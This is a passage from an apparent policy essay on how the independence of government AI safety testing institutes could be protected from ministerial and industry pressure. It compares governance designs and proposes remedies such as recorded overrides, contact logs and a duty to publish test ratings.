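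The threat of dismissal has limits here, though. A minister who dismissed the head a week before the release would draw attention to the report they wanted to hide. A head who could easily find a better-paid job might also publish it and accept dismissal. It is safer for the minister to appoint someone who would never publish such a report.

If the minister can remove the head only for cause, the head can publish the result and stay in the job. The minister can still cut next year's budget or ask the security services to classify the result, and they would have a plausible reason to classify a report about attacks on hospitals. The company can threaten to refuse access to its next model. The head might also favour the company for private reasons, perhaps because they hope to work there, and the minister could do little about that without proof of misconduct. If the result turned out to be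 wrong, the company would have lost sales because of an official whom voters cannot remove, though it could respond with its own evidence.

The industry-funded body is harder to predict. Board members from rival companies may want the failure published because it hurts a competitor, or they may agree to a quiet retest because their own models will be tested next. A quiet retest seems more likely if the same few companies meet every month. Ministers can say the industry was responsible, but experiments on blame suggest that the public may still hold ministers responsible for trusting it.

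The comparison changes if the testers can also block the release. In all four designs, the company would then press for a conditional pass instead of silence, and its workers as well as its managers would protest to the minister. A ministry unit looks better in this case, because the elected politician who makes the decision is clearly the one who answers for it. A design in which the head can be removed only for cause looks worse, unless the minister can openly overrule the head.

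### Partial remedies

A single fixed term of about five years would stop ministers from offering reappointment as a reward, but it would not help in the example if the minister could still dismiss the head at will. The law would also need a rule for vacancies, since AISI and its American counterpart have both had temporary heads for months. It could let a deputy take over automatically, with the same protection from dismissal, and set a deadline for naming a successor.

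A duty to give written reasons for a dismissal would burden the government very little. If it had applied from the announcement of an appointment, the Commerce Department would have had to explain why it dropped Burns. The reasons might be false, but a court or committee could check them against the evidence. Ministers could avoid the duty by getting the head to resign, as they probably did with the chair of Britain's Competition and Markets Authority. The law could partly close this gap by making ministers publish any payment or promise of another post, and by letting the departing head publish a statement.

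Shared appointment makes it less likely that the head is the minister's ally, but the evidence on other regulators gives little reason for optimism. AI adds another difficulty because few people are qualified and most of them have worked for the companies. A body with a veto could therefore always find a reason to reject a candidate and leave the post empty. Shared appointment suits a standards board better. The government, parliament and scientific academies could each fill some of the seats, and Nguyen and colleagues would reserve others for allied governments and public interest groups.

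Requiring ministers to put their overrides on record would deal more directly with the example. The minister could hold back a report for, say, 28 days, but only by signing an order that gave a reason and sending it to Parliament. If the reason was secret, the order would go to a committee of members cleared to read it. The order would lapse unless Parliament renewed it, as an emergency direction to the Bank of England does. Ministers have never used that power over the Bank, and a minister who wanted to help one company would probably be just as reluctant to sign an order giving that as the reason. A similar rule in the United States would have made the June 2026 halt to CAISI's assessments public at once.

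The obvious way for a minister to get round such a rule is to telephone the head. The law could require the head to record every contact with ministers or their advisers about a particular model, and to publish the record after the model's release. A head who wanted to please the minister might still leave out a call, but that would be illegal.

A duty to publish protects the test result no matter who heads the institute, and in the United States it would probably survive *Slaughter*. The duty needs a deadline, because otherwise the minister in the example could still delay publication by asking for further checks. The law could require the institute to publish a short rating by the day of release, even if the full report took longer. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a public rating, confidential findings for the company and classified details of dangerous abilities, which would let security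 officials withhold some of the findings but not all of them.

The duty should also cover the test standards and the rules for reviewing models. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the administration would not comment on whether it planned to publish its framework for voluntary reviews. If the framework stayed unpublished, companies that were not at the briefing might have had to decide whether to take part without seeing the rules.

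As long as access is voluntary, a company that expects a bad rating can refuse the test. The institute could publish a list of the models it asked to test and the companies that refused, much as AISI disclosed that it had no access to Mythos 5.1. That would embarrass a company that needs to reassure customers, but might not trouble one that sells mainly to its own government. Enforcement would also be slow. A court could order the institute to publish an overdue rating, but probably only after the model was in use.
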